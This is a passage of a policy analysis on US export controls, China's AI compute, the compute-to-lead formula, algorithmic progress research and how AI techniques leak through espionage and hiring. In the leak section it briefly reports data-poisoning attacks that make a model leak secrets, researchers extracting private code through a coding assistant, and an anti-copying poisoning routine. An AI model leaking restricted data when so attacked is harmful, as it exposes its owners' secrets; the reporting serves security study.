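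The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit is equal to 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Tencent's lease with Oracle, by comparison, covered 100,000 chips. Splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the limit, because the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network.

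Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It removes some of the ways foundries and packaging companies could certify for themselves that a Chinese designer's chip needed no licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to withhold chips from ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to Financial Times reporting cited by ChinaTalk.

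BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which would make many past deals violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable", and the earlier advice could help a company that challenges the rule in court.

### What Chinese companies say

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and the company will increasingly train Qwen on its own chips. Zhipu has postponed releases, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies may find it convenient to blame Washington for late models, but there is also evidence from suppliers, as Bloomberg has reported that Asian data centres now have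 computing capacity to spare.

The large companies have stockpiles and are first in line for the best Chinese chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have neither advantage, and they need to keep releasing new models to raise money. Bloomberg Intelligence expects higher rental prices to hit them hardest and thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot may have to delay their stock market listings, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*.

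If the rule stopped all rental, China would have about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, which is more than it has now but fewer than the 8.8 million the Institute for Progress forecast before the rule. The actual effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that by the end of 2028, each additional tenth of rented capacity the rule stops would delay China's large-scale computing power by a little over a month.

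### Ways around the rule

The simplest way around the rule may be to rent chips in the United States. The rule covers exports, and chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company can still use them. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Renting from an American provider would at least let the US government see who is using the chips and cut off their access.

Chinese companies can also obtain computing power through the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The exemption covers ranking and suggesting content but not generating it. The same chips can do both, and outsiders can't see which they are doing, so BIS will have to find out how DayOne's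 customer uses them.

Middlemen could also move the business to countries that attract less attention, such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, but enforcing it requires finding out who the real customer is. BIS can also approve any application it chooses, since it judges them case by case and has not said which factors it will consider. It is unclear how willing BIS is to refuse them. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Commerce Department, and after Huang resigned over the Megaspeed affair, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him.

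### Congress and Beijing

Several bills in Congress would tighten the controls further. The Remote Access Security Act, for example, would give the restrictions on rental a clearer legal basis. In early December lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported. Democrats won the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

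Rhodium Group estimated the effects of stricter and looser US policy. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the American advantage in 2027 doubles from 6 to 12 times. In the loose scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers. The table gives the ratio of American computing power to what Chinese companies can use in 2030.

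| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls achieve the most if Chinese factories do badly. If the factories do well, strict controls give the United States only the same advantage that loose controls would if the factories did badly. Rhodium Group thinks US policy will probably end up between strict and loose controls, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation.

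Beijing has restricted American chips too. It blocked the H200 to make Chinese companies use domestic chips. Its regulators have also told new data centres with any state funding to install only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' sources cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. This gives Huawei and its competitors guaranteed customers while their products are still worse than Nvidia's.

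Beijing's import block probably did Chinese laboratories little harm while they could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, because they could train on American hardware abroad and leave the market at home to Huawei. The American rule of November makes the block more harmful to them. If Beijing lifted the block and Washington kept granting licences, 890,000 H200s would replace about three quarters of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies now rent. The rule's effect therefore depends partly on how much computing power Beijing is willing to give up to support its chip industry.

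### Has China pooled its chips?

The AI Futures Project assumed that China would start merging its companies' computing power in 2026 and nearly finish by 2027. There is little sign of this so far. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for H200s for their own data centres, DeepSeek and Moonshot are planning separate stock market listings, and Chinese companies are fighting a price war with one another.

Pilz and Khan's figures suggest that computing power is more concentrated among leading developers in the United States than in China. The top five American developers have 10 times as much as the top five Chinese developers, while all American users together have eight times as much as all Chinese users. The American five's share of their country's total is therefore about a quarter larger than the Chinese five's share of theirs. If the American five used 80% of the US total, for example, the Chinese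 five would use 64% of China's.

Individual companies are harder to compare because few publish figures. By the AI Futures Project's count, OpenAI had roughly five to ten times as much computing power as DeepSeek in 2025. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as much as all Chinese companies together now rent in large clusters. ByteDance has much more computing power than DeepSeek. If its share of the chips at DayOne's Johor sites matches its probable share of DayOne's revenue, it gained roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents there in the first ten months of 2026. That is about a quarter of Anthropic's total, though ByteDance also has chips in China and needs many of them to run its apps.

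The Chinese government could order companies to share their computing power, but that would not create one large machine. ChinaTalk's figures imply that only about 3.6 million of China's H100-equivalents are suitable for training the most advanced models. A third of these are in rented clusters abroad, and the US government can now cut off access to them. The rest are a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips that need different software. Even combined, the 3.6 million would be only about a third of what Google has.

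China has built a network that spreads AI work across computing centres more than a thousand miles apart, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services. Such a network could make it easier to pool chips, but one laboratory would still need authority over chips that belong to its competitors. A chip shortage may concentrate computing power without a government order. If the start-ups can no longer rent enough chips to train new models, their engineers may move to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which still have enough.

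## How many months of lead a computing advantage buys

The top five American developers have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, but at recent growth rates that gives them a lead of only about ten months. Compute grows and algorithms improve so fast in both countries that Chinese laboratories soon have what American ones had a year earlier. Each further step in capability also takes several times as much compute as the one before, so even a large advantage in compute puts a developer only a few steps ahead.

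### From a ratio to months

Suppose that two countries know the same algorithms and that effective compute grows by the same factor each year in both. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own growth has made up the difference in chips:

lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A ratio of 16 gives a lead of 2.77 / 2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. A ratio of 10 gives about 10 months, and a ratio of 4 about 6. Each doubling of the ratio adds about three months. The United States would need more than 3,000 times as much compute as China for a lead of three years.

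The table applies the formula to several ratios. The last column assumes that algorithms stand still and only compute grows.

| US-to-China ratio | What the ratio compares | Lead if effective compute grows 15 times a year (months) | Lead if it grows 5 times a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest American project and a pooled Chinese one (AI Futures Project, upper figure) | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 to 1, if copying American outputs were worth four times the chips | 6 | 10 |
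| 5 | National shares of chips in 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 7 | 12 |
| 8 | Chips that each country's companies can use (Pilz and Khan) | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | Top five developers on each side (Pilz and Khan) | 10 | 17 |
| 16 | AI computing power as a whole (80,000 Hours) | 12 | 21 |

These growth rates are only an illustration. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth by a factor of 4.1 a year in the training compute of notable models, and faster growth for the very best ones. The two columns also show that when both countries share the same techniques, faster algorithmic progress shortens the lead, because it helps the follower reach the leader's old level sooner.

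The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, the institute started with the compute available to leading laboratories, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad, and converted the ratio into time using the past relationship between compute and capability. The formula gives 13 months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The institute also thinks that copying American outputs lets Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead, which 80,000 Hours likens to having four times as many chips. Four times as many chips would reduce the ratio from 16 to 4, which exactly halves the lead in the formula. The institute's method is therefore probably much the same as the formula, so the close agreement between 12 and 13 months does little to confirm either number.

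The lag that researchers actually observe is a better check. Epoch AI's average of seven months would correspond to a compute ratio of only about 5 to 1. ChinaTalk adds roughly two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. The total of nine months matches what the formula gives for Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8 to 1. For a ratio of 16 to 1, the formula gives a lag three or four months longer than that. How surprising it is that Chinese models are so close therefore depends a good deal on which chips one counts.

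The formula leaves out several things that could change the result:

- American laboratories may know techniques that Chinese ones do not, which would lengthen the lead.
- Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models. Without this, the gap could almost double, by an estimate from Khan in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.
- The two countries' compute may grow at different rates. If the American advantage grew by a quarter each year, the lead would lengthen by about a month a year.
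- A country can put a larger share of its chips into one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run.
- The pace may change. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows faster growth in capability since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no speedup as of August 2026.

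### How fast algorithms improve

In the table, a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of 12 months if algorithms improve threefold a year and 21 months if they don't improve at all. The threefold figure comes from research that Gundlach and colleagues review. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year is also about threefold.

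A weakness of such estimates is that developers usually apply new techniques to larger models, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from the technique and how much from the size. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total about tenfold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two, and to find out whether some companies have techniques that others lack. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

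ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, where a score of 50% means odds of one to one. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect represents progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute. The remainder is everything specific to a single model.

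Mertens and colleagues convert an effect into an equivalent multiple of compute by dividing it by 0.79 and raising ten to the result. The period effect for the newest models is 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. From early 2023 to late 2024, this works out to a little more than threefold a year, in line with the older estimate.

But this result is less reliable than it looks. The equation assigns all of the shared progress to the period before mid-2024 and none to the months after. When the analysis includes only the ten major developers, the gain falls to about 2.2 times, which is too small to distinguish statistically from no gain.

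Differences between developers are larger. Some companies need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score, mainly when they build smaller models. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency make 41 times better use of their compute than those at the 10th. A company therefore cannot count on its secret techniques working every time, and a rival that learned one would not necessarily get equally good results.

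For the best models, compute matters far more than these differences. Mertens and colleagues compared the top model in their data from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The added compute alone would have raised the score even more, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. Compute accounted for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last.

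Starting the comparison at Llama 2 makes compute look more important than it was. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, and reaching GPT-4.5 from there took less additional compute. The compute figures for closed models are also outsiders' guesses, but compute remains the main factor when Mertens and colleagues exclude those models.

They also excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added these, the frontier depended somewhat less on compute. This matters for 2026 because nearly all leading models now reason, and developers spend more than half their compute on post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to as much as ten times more pre-training compute. At 15-fold growth a year, that one idea produced up to about ten months of progress.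 Reasoning models also need much more compute to run, so a country short of chips can use them less.

Below the frontier, efficiency improves very quickly. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, needed 50 times less compute at the end of the study than at the start. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests an even faster rate for matching what an earlier model could do. One commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks efficient by comparison.

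Imitating older models is cheap and helps China stay close, but it helps much less with building a model better than any that exists. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant at the frontier without better access to compute than its rivals.

### Techniques that work best at scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain the 22,000-fold gain differently. They suspected that some techniques save little compute in a small model but a lot in a large one. If so, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from developers applying a few techniques to ever more compute.

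They tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements and measuring how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. A model combining the main ones needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the standard type of language model before 2017. Multiplying their separate effects would give a 21.7-fold saving, so the improvements partly overlap.

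The exception was the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a Transformer can relate all the words to one another at once. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the compute developers were using in 2023, and estimate that an early Transformer would need about 350 times less than an LSTM at that scale.

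Another large gain came from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, named after a DeepMind model. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting the balance saved little computation in small models but gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to about 3,400-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The Transformer and the new balance account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

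The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, about 100,000 times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a slight error in the slope of a curve becomes very large when extrapolated to that scale. The study also ends in 2023. But it is plausible that some techniques become more valuable with scale, which would affect the formula.

Both countries have the Transformer, but if its benefit grows with compute, a Chinese laboratory gets less out of it than an American one with 16 times as many chips. This does not by itself lengthen the lead, because the Chinese laboratory will build an equally good model once it has the compute that the American one had, and the time this takes depends on how fast compute grows. It would be a mistake to count the Transformer's growing benefit as new algorithmic progress on top of the growth in compute. If all of the supposed threefold yearly improvement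 in algorithms were of this kind, effective compute would grow only fivefold a year, and a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 21 months.

A 16-to-1 computing advantage probably gives a lead of between 12 and 21 months, since there have also been new techniques such as reasoning. The higher the true figure, the more of China's progress needs another explanation, such as copied outputs or the way Chinese companies divide up their chips.

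### What it takes to invent a technique

A shortage of chips could also prevent Chinese researchers from finding new techniques. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the calculations that the experiments in the original paper took and the processing power of the chips they ran on.

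About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and the inventors only had to check that they ran well on many chips. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight chips from 2016. A single H100 could repeat all of their published experiments in little more than a day.

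Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The computation needed per innovation is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the hardware needed by a factor of about 2.1. If this continues, a typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s in 2028. Any serious Chinese laboratory could obtain that many, and China as a whole has thousands of times as many.

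These figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out most of the computing that research uses. Barnett notes that failed attempts and later tests at larger scale would add to them. If only one idea in twenty worked and the others took as much computing to test, an estimate of 1,000 H100s would rise to 20,000. Barnett also had to leave out the secret techniques of closed American models, and did not study post-training.

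AI companies' spending suggests that research needs a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the compute that AI laboratories pay for goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can learn from American companies' successes, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

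Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones (eWeek, *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). The extra compute lets American laboratories train larger experimental models and pursue research that may take years to produce results. The upper end of Lin's range is far above other estimates, but even ten times the chips would let a laboratory try ten times as many ideas.

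Testing at scale is the more serious problem if Gundlach and colleagues are right. A technique that saves a lot of compute in a very large model may do little for a small one, or even make it worse. A laboratory with few chips might discard such a technique without learning how well it works in a large one. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but developers had to train much larger models to find out how good it was.

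A laboratory that adopts a technique someone else has proved can skip many of the failed experiments, but it still has to train a new model. In Epoch AI's example, the training run lasts three months, during which American companies also move ahead. And a technique that works equally well for everyone leaves the compute ratio unchanged. Chinese laboratories would have to keep better methods secret to overtake the United States with them, but most of these laboratories publish, so American companies can use their best ideas too.

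AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese researchers with leading the world in research on model efficiency, although they mostly use it to build products like those American companies already sell. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese researchers innovate faster overall. It points out that Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and that American laboratories can pay for the best researchers. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

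### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a company that seemed to overcome a shortage of chips. It released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. After the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. DeepSeek had only 100 to 150 engineers, according to *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* (Am I Stronger Yet?). Early testers found R1 slightly worse than o1 but better than almost every other model.

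The widely quoted $6 million is a believable cost for renting the chips for the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 trillion trillion calculations. An H100 running at 40% of its on-paper speed would need about 2.8 million hours for this, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek had spent an estimated $1.6 billion on servers for all its work. A rival would need millions of dollars to repeat the final run, but something closer to the larger sum, plus salaries, to build a company like DeepSeek.

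Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took about ten times as much compute as training R1. At threefold progress a year, algorithms alone would take about two years to save that much, and DeepSeek was only months behind. Part of the difference may come from the guess itself, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. The base model was also older than o1, and R1 was not quite as good as o1. But DeepSeek's engineering clearly explains part of the difference. DeepSeek had invented multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself. That count probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work.

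DeepSeek does not stand out in the estimates by Mertens and colleagues. They estimate that its models use compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, compared with about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen and 60 times for Microsoft, which specialised in small models. DeepSeek's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8, and the range for OpenAI is too wide to tell which of the two companies is more efficient. The study excludes reasoning models, so it does not cover R1.

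Remarks attributed to Liang in July 2026 allow a rough test of the formula. They put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. For a ratio of 20 to 1 and 15-fold growth, the formula gives a lag of 13 months. If the remarks are accurate, DeepSeek is about as far behind as its chip supply would imply, with no large advantage in efficiency. To reach its goal of a three-to-six-month lag at the same growth rate, it would need five to ten times as much compute relative to the leaders, or equally valuable techniques that American companies did not adopt.

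## How algorithmic advances leak

The US lead in chips is worth more if American laboratories also know techniques that Chinese laboratories lack. But techniques are hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), concludes that techniques are much harder to guard than model weights.

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few protected servers. An algorithmic insight may fit into a few sentences. It exists in code, notes, slides and chat messages on many people's computers, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Someone can pass it on in conversation or take it to a new job.

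As Aschenbrenner argued, a stolen insight also stays useful for longer than a stolen model. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that made language models much better at following instructions. A company that learned the method before publication could not have used it the same day, but would have had an advantage in each later generation of its models.

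### What makes a technique spread

Small ideas spread most easily. Participants in RAND's study thought the idea behind the Transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training pipeline can contain tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorise, so a thief would have to copy the files.

How likely an insight is to leak also depends on how many people need to know it to do their jobs. A few researchers can keep an experimental result to themselves, but once a company uses a technique in its main models, it usually has to explain the technique to engineers and operations staff.

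How a spy could get an insight depends on whether it is written down. A hacker can copy a design document, but not a researcher's sense of which experiments are a waste of time. However, in testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*) warns that companies are now writing down such knowledge so that AI agents can use it. Hackers can then steal it like any other file.

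Outsiders can see some algorithmic advances in the finished product. Anyone who tried OpenAI's o1 could tell that it worked through a problem at length before answering, so rivals learned what to aim for. A better way of filtering training data would not be obvious from using the model.

An insight is more useful to a rival if it transfers to other tasks and hardware. The Transformer works for text, images and video, and on any company's chips. A trick for getting more speed out of Google's chips would be of little use to a laboratory that trains on Huawei's.

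Algorithmic advances also vary greatly in how long they stay useful. Some give a company an advantage for only weeks, while the Transformer, which Google published in 2017, is still in use. A company also loses its advantage if a rival discovers the same thing independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an algorithmic insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Large, complicated insights are harder to steal, but the most valuable ones may be small and simple.

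### The channels

Much of the spread of algorithmic advances is legal. Rivals read papers and technical reports, and they can learn from a model by using it, measuring its speed or distilling it. They also hire one another's researchers and, according to the AI Futures Project, question them about their former employers' methods.

American courts give companies some freedom to do this. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to bring secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. She held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

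Hiring probably spreads fewer ideas to China than between American companies, since most of the Chinese-origin researchers in the study Qian cites stayed at American institutions. But one person is enough to pass on a small idea, and Lohn notes that the Chinese government has tempted and coerced AI researchers to move to China.

People also give away secrets by accident, for example when they talk too freely at a conference or work on a laptop in a public place. Companies make such mistakes too. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Lohn told the commission that Chinese readers would have noticed a routine in the code meant to poison models that copy Anthropic's.

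Algorithmic advances leak illegally when insiders steal them or hackers break in. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study of Chinese economic espionage, Tromblay (2025) considers insiders more damaging. Some take files when they leave, some pass on information for years while employed, and others let hackers in. Hackers often depend on an employee's mistake. In 2010 Google announced that attackers from China had stolen part of its source code. They got in after an employee clicked a link in a message.

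### What RAND's experts found

For the RAND report, 20 experts judged which kinds of attack would be feasible for five classes of attacker. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in writing. The weakest class of attacker is roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and $1,000. The strongest is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

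The final list has 44 kinds of attack. RAND took 38 of them from its earlier study of model weights and added six for insights:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning from former employees
- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

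Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but a hidden microphone can record an idea in a minute.

The experts thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit weaknesses such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, employees who fall for a deception, and former employees. These attacks need little technical skill because they rely on mistakes by people and organisations. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, meaning spying through people.

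An AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also reveal restricted parts of it to employees who aren't allowed to see them. In 2025, security researchers showed that they could use GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, to extract source code from private projects.

These findings are expert opinions about what attackers could do, and they don't estimate how often each attack happens. Most of the participants worked in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so they may have been better at judging how a secret could leak than how much a rival could do with it. The finding about human error has better support because it also fits the publicly known cases.

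### What has been proved

The best-documented theft of AI know-how for use in China was committed by Linwei Ding, the Google employee whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited in 2024. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

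While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said an intern used his identification card to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

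In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding later hoped to make money from the Chinese government.

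Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction.

The courts have therefore established that an insider stole AI secrets while building a business in China, but not that he did it for the Chinese state. There is also no public evidence that the theft helped any Chinese laboratory. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, and the files were about running a large computing cluster, so they would have been less useful for designing a better model. The case reveals more about security. According to the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept it up for almost a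 year at one of the world's richest technology companies.

In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, which the department says gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry says the country's achievements in AI have nothing to do with stolen secrets.

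In another well-established case, in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. It is unclear what happened to the stolen information. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

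Several other cases are still allegations. In August 2025 xAI sued one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li. According to xAI's complaint, he admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the later suit against OpenAI, xAI failed to show that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

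In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind the television in an executive conference room (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). If the charge is true, this is an example of the indoor surveillance that RAND added to its list. Not every case involves China. In February, a grand jury indicted three Iranian engineers in Silicon Valley over technology taken from Google (Ritti, 2026, *US feds say trade secrets with security implications stolen, accessed from Iran*).

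### How long a technique stays exclusive

Court cases are of little use for estimating how quickly techniques reach China, because most of the spread is legal. Comparing the dates on which each country first showed a technique is more direct. The table does this for three American advances and one Chinese advance.

| Advance | First shown | Counterpart in the other country | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
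| Realistic video up to a minute long | OpenAI's Sora, February 2024 | Kuaishou's Kling, June 2024 | 4 months |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, preview in November 2024 and full release in January 2025 | 2 to 4 months |
| Muon, a more efficient way to adjust weights during training | American researchers, October 2024 | Moonshot, February 2025 | 4 months |
| GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Allen Institute for AI, February 2025 | 12 months |

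All of these delays can be explained without theft. Muon's inventors published their code, so Moonshot only had to make the method work in large models. Sora used a kind of Transformer that American academics had described in 2022. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, opened Kling to users half a year before OpenAI released Sora to the public.

Reasoning models are a better test because OpenAI kept its method secret and hid most of o1's reasoning from users. But DeepSeek already had much of what it needed, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning method it had published seven months before o1 appeared to improve a model's mathematics. OpenAI's announcement then showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, and that answers improved when the model had more time to think. Moonshot released a similar reasoning model on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's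 head of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

The delay is longer if it is counted from the discovery inside the laboratory. OpenAI's staff were discussing Q*, a forerunner of o1, in November 2023, 14 months before the full release of R1. Outsiders don't know the internal date for most techniques, so the delays in the table are probably too short. The table is also biased towards techniques that spread, because it cannot include secrets that American companies have kept.

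The compute formula gives a rough estimate of how much such delays matter. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year and American laboratories are four months ahead on every technique. That advantage would be equivalent to having 1.4 times as many chips, and if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it would lengthen the overall lead by about a month and a half. A 14-month advantage on every technique would be equivalent to having 3.6 times as many chips and would add almost six months. The real benefit is probably smaller than in the 14-month case, since both countries build on many published techniques.

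Ideas also travel from China to the United States. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit in Seattle, and Nvidia both used DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. Nvidia used it for its Nemotron reasoning models, which it also trained on outputs from R1. DeepSeek's R1 paper described two approaches that had not worked, which could save other laboratories from trying them. Lohn adds that even large American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data there.

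OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose their methods, so it is unclear how much they have learned from Chinese research. But they can read that research as soon as it is published, while Chinese laboratories have to work out the methods that American ones keep secret. As long as Chinese laboratories keep publishing, this gives the United States an advantage even without better inventions.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

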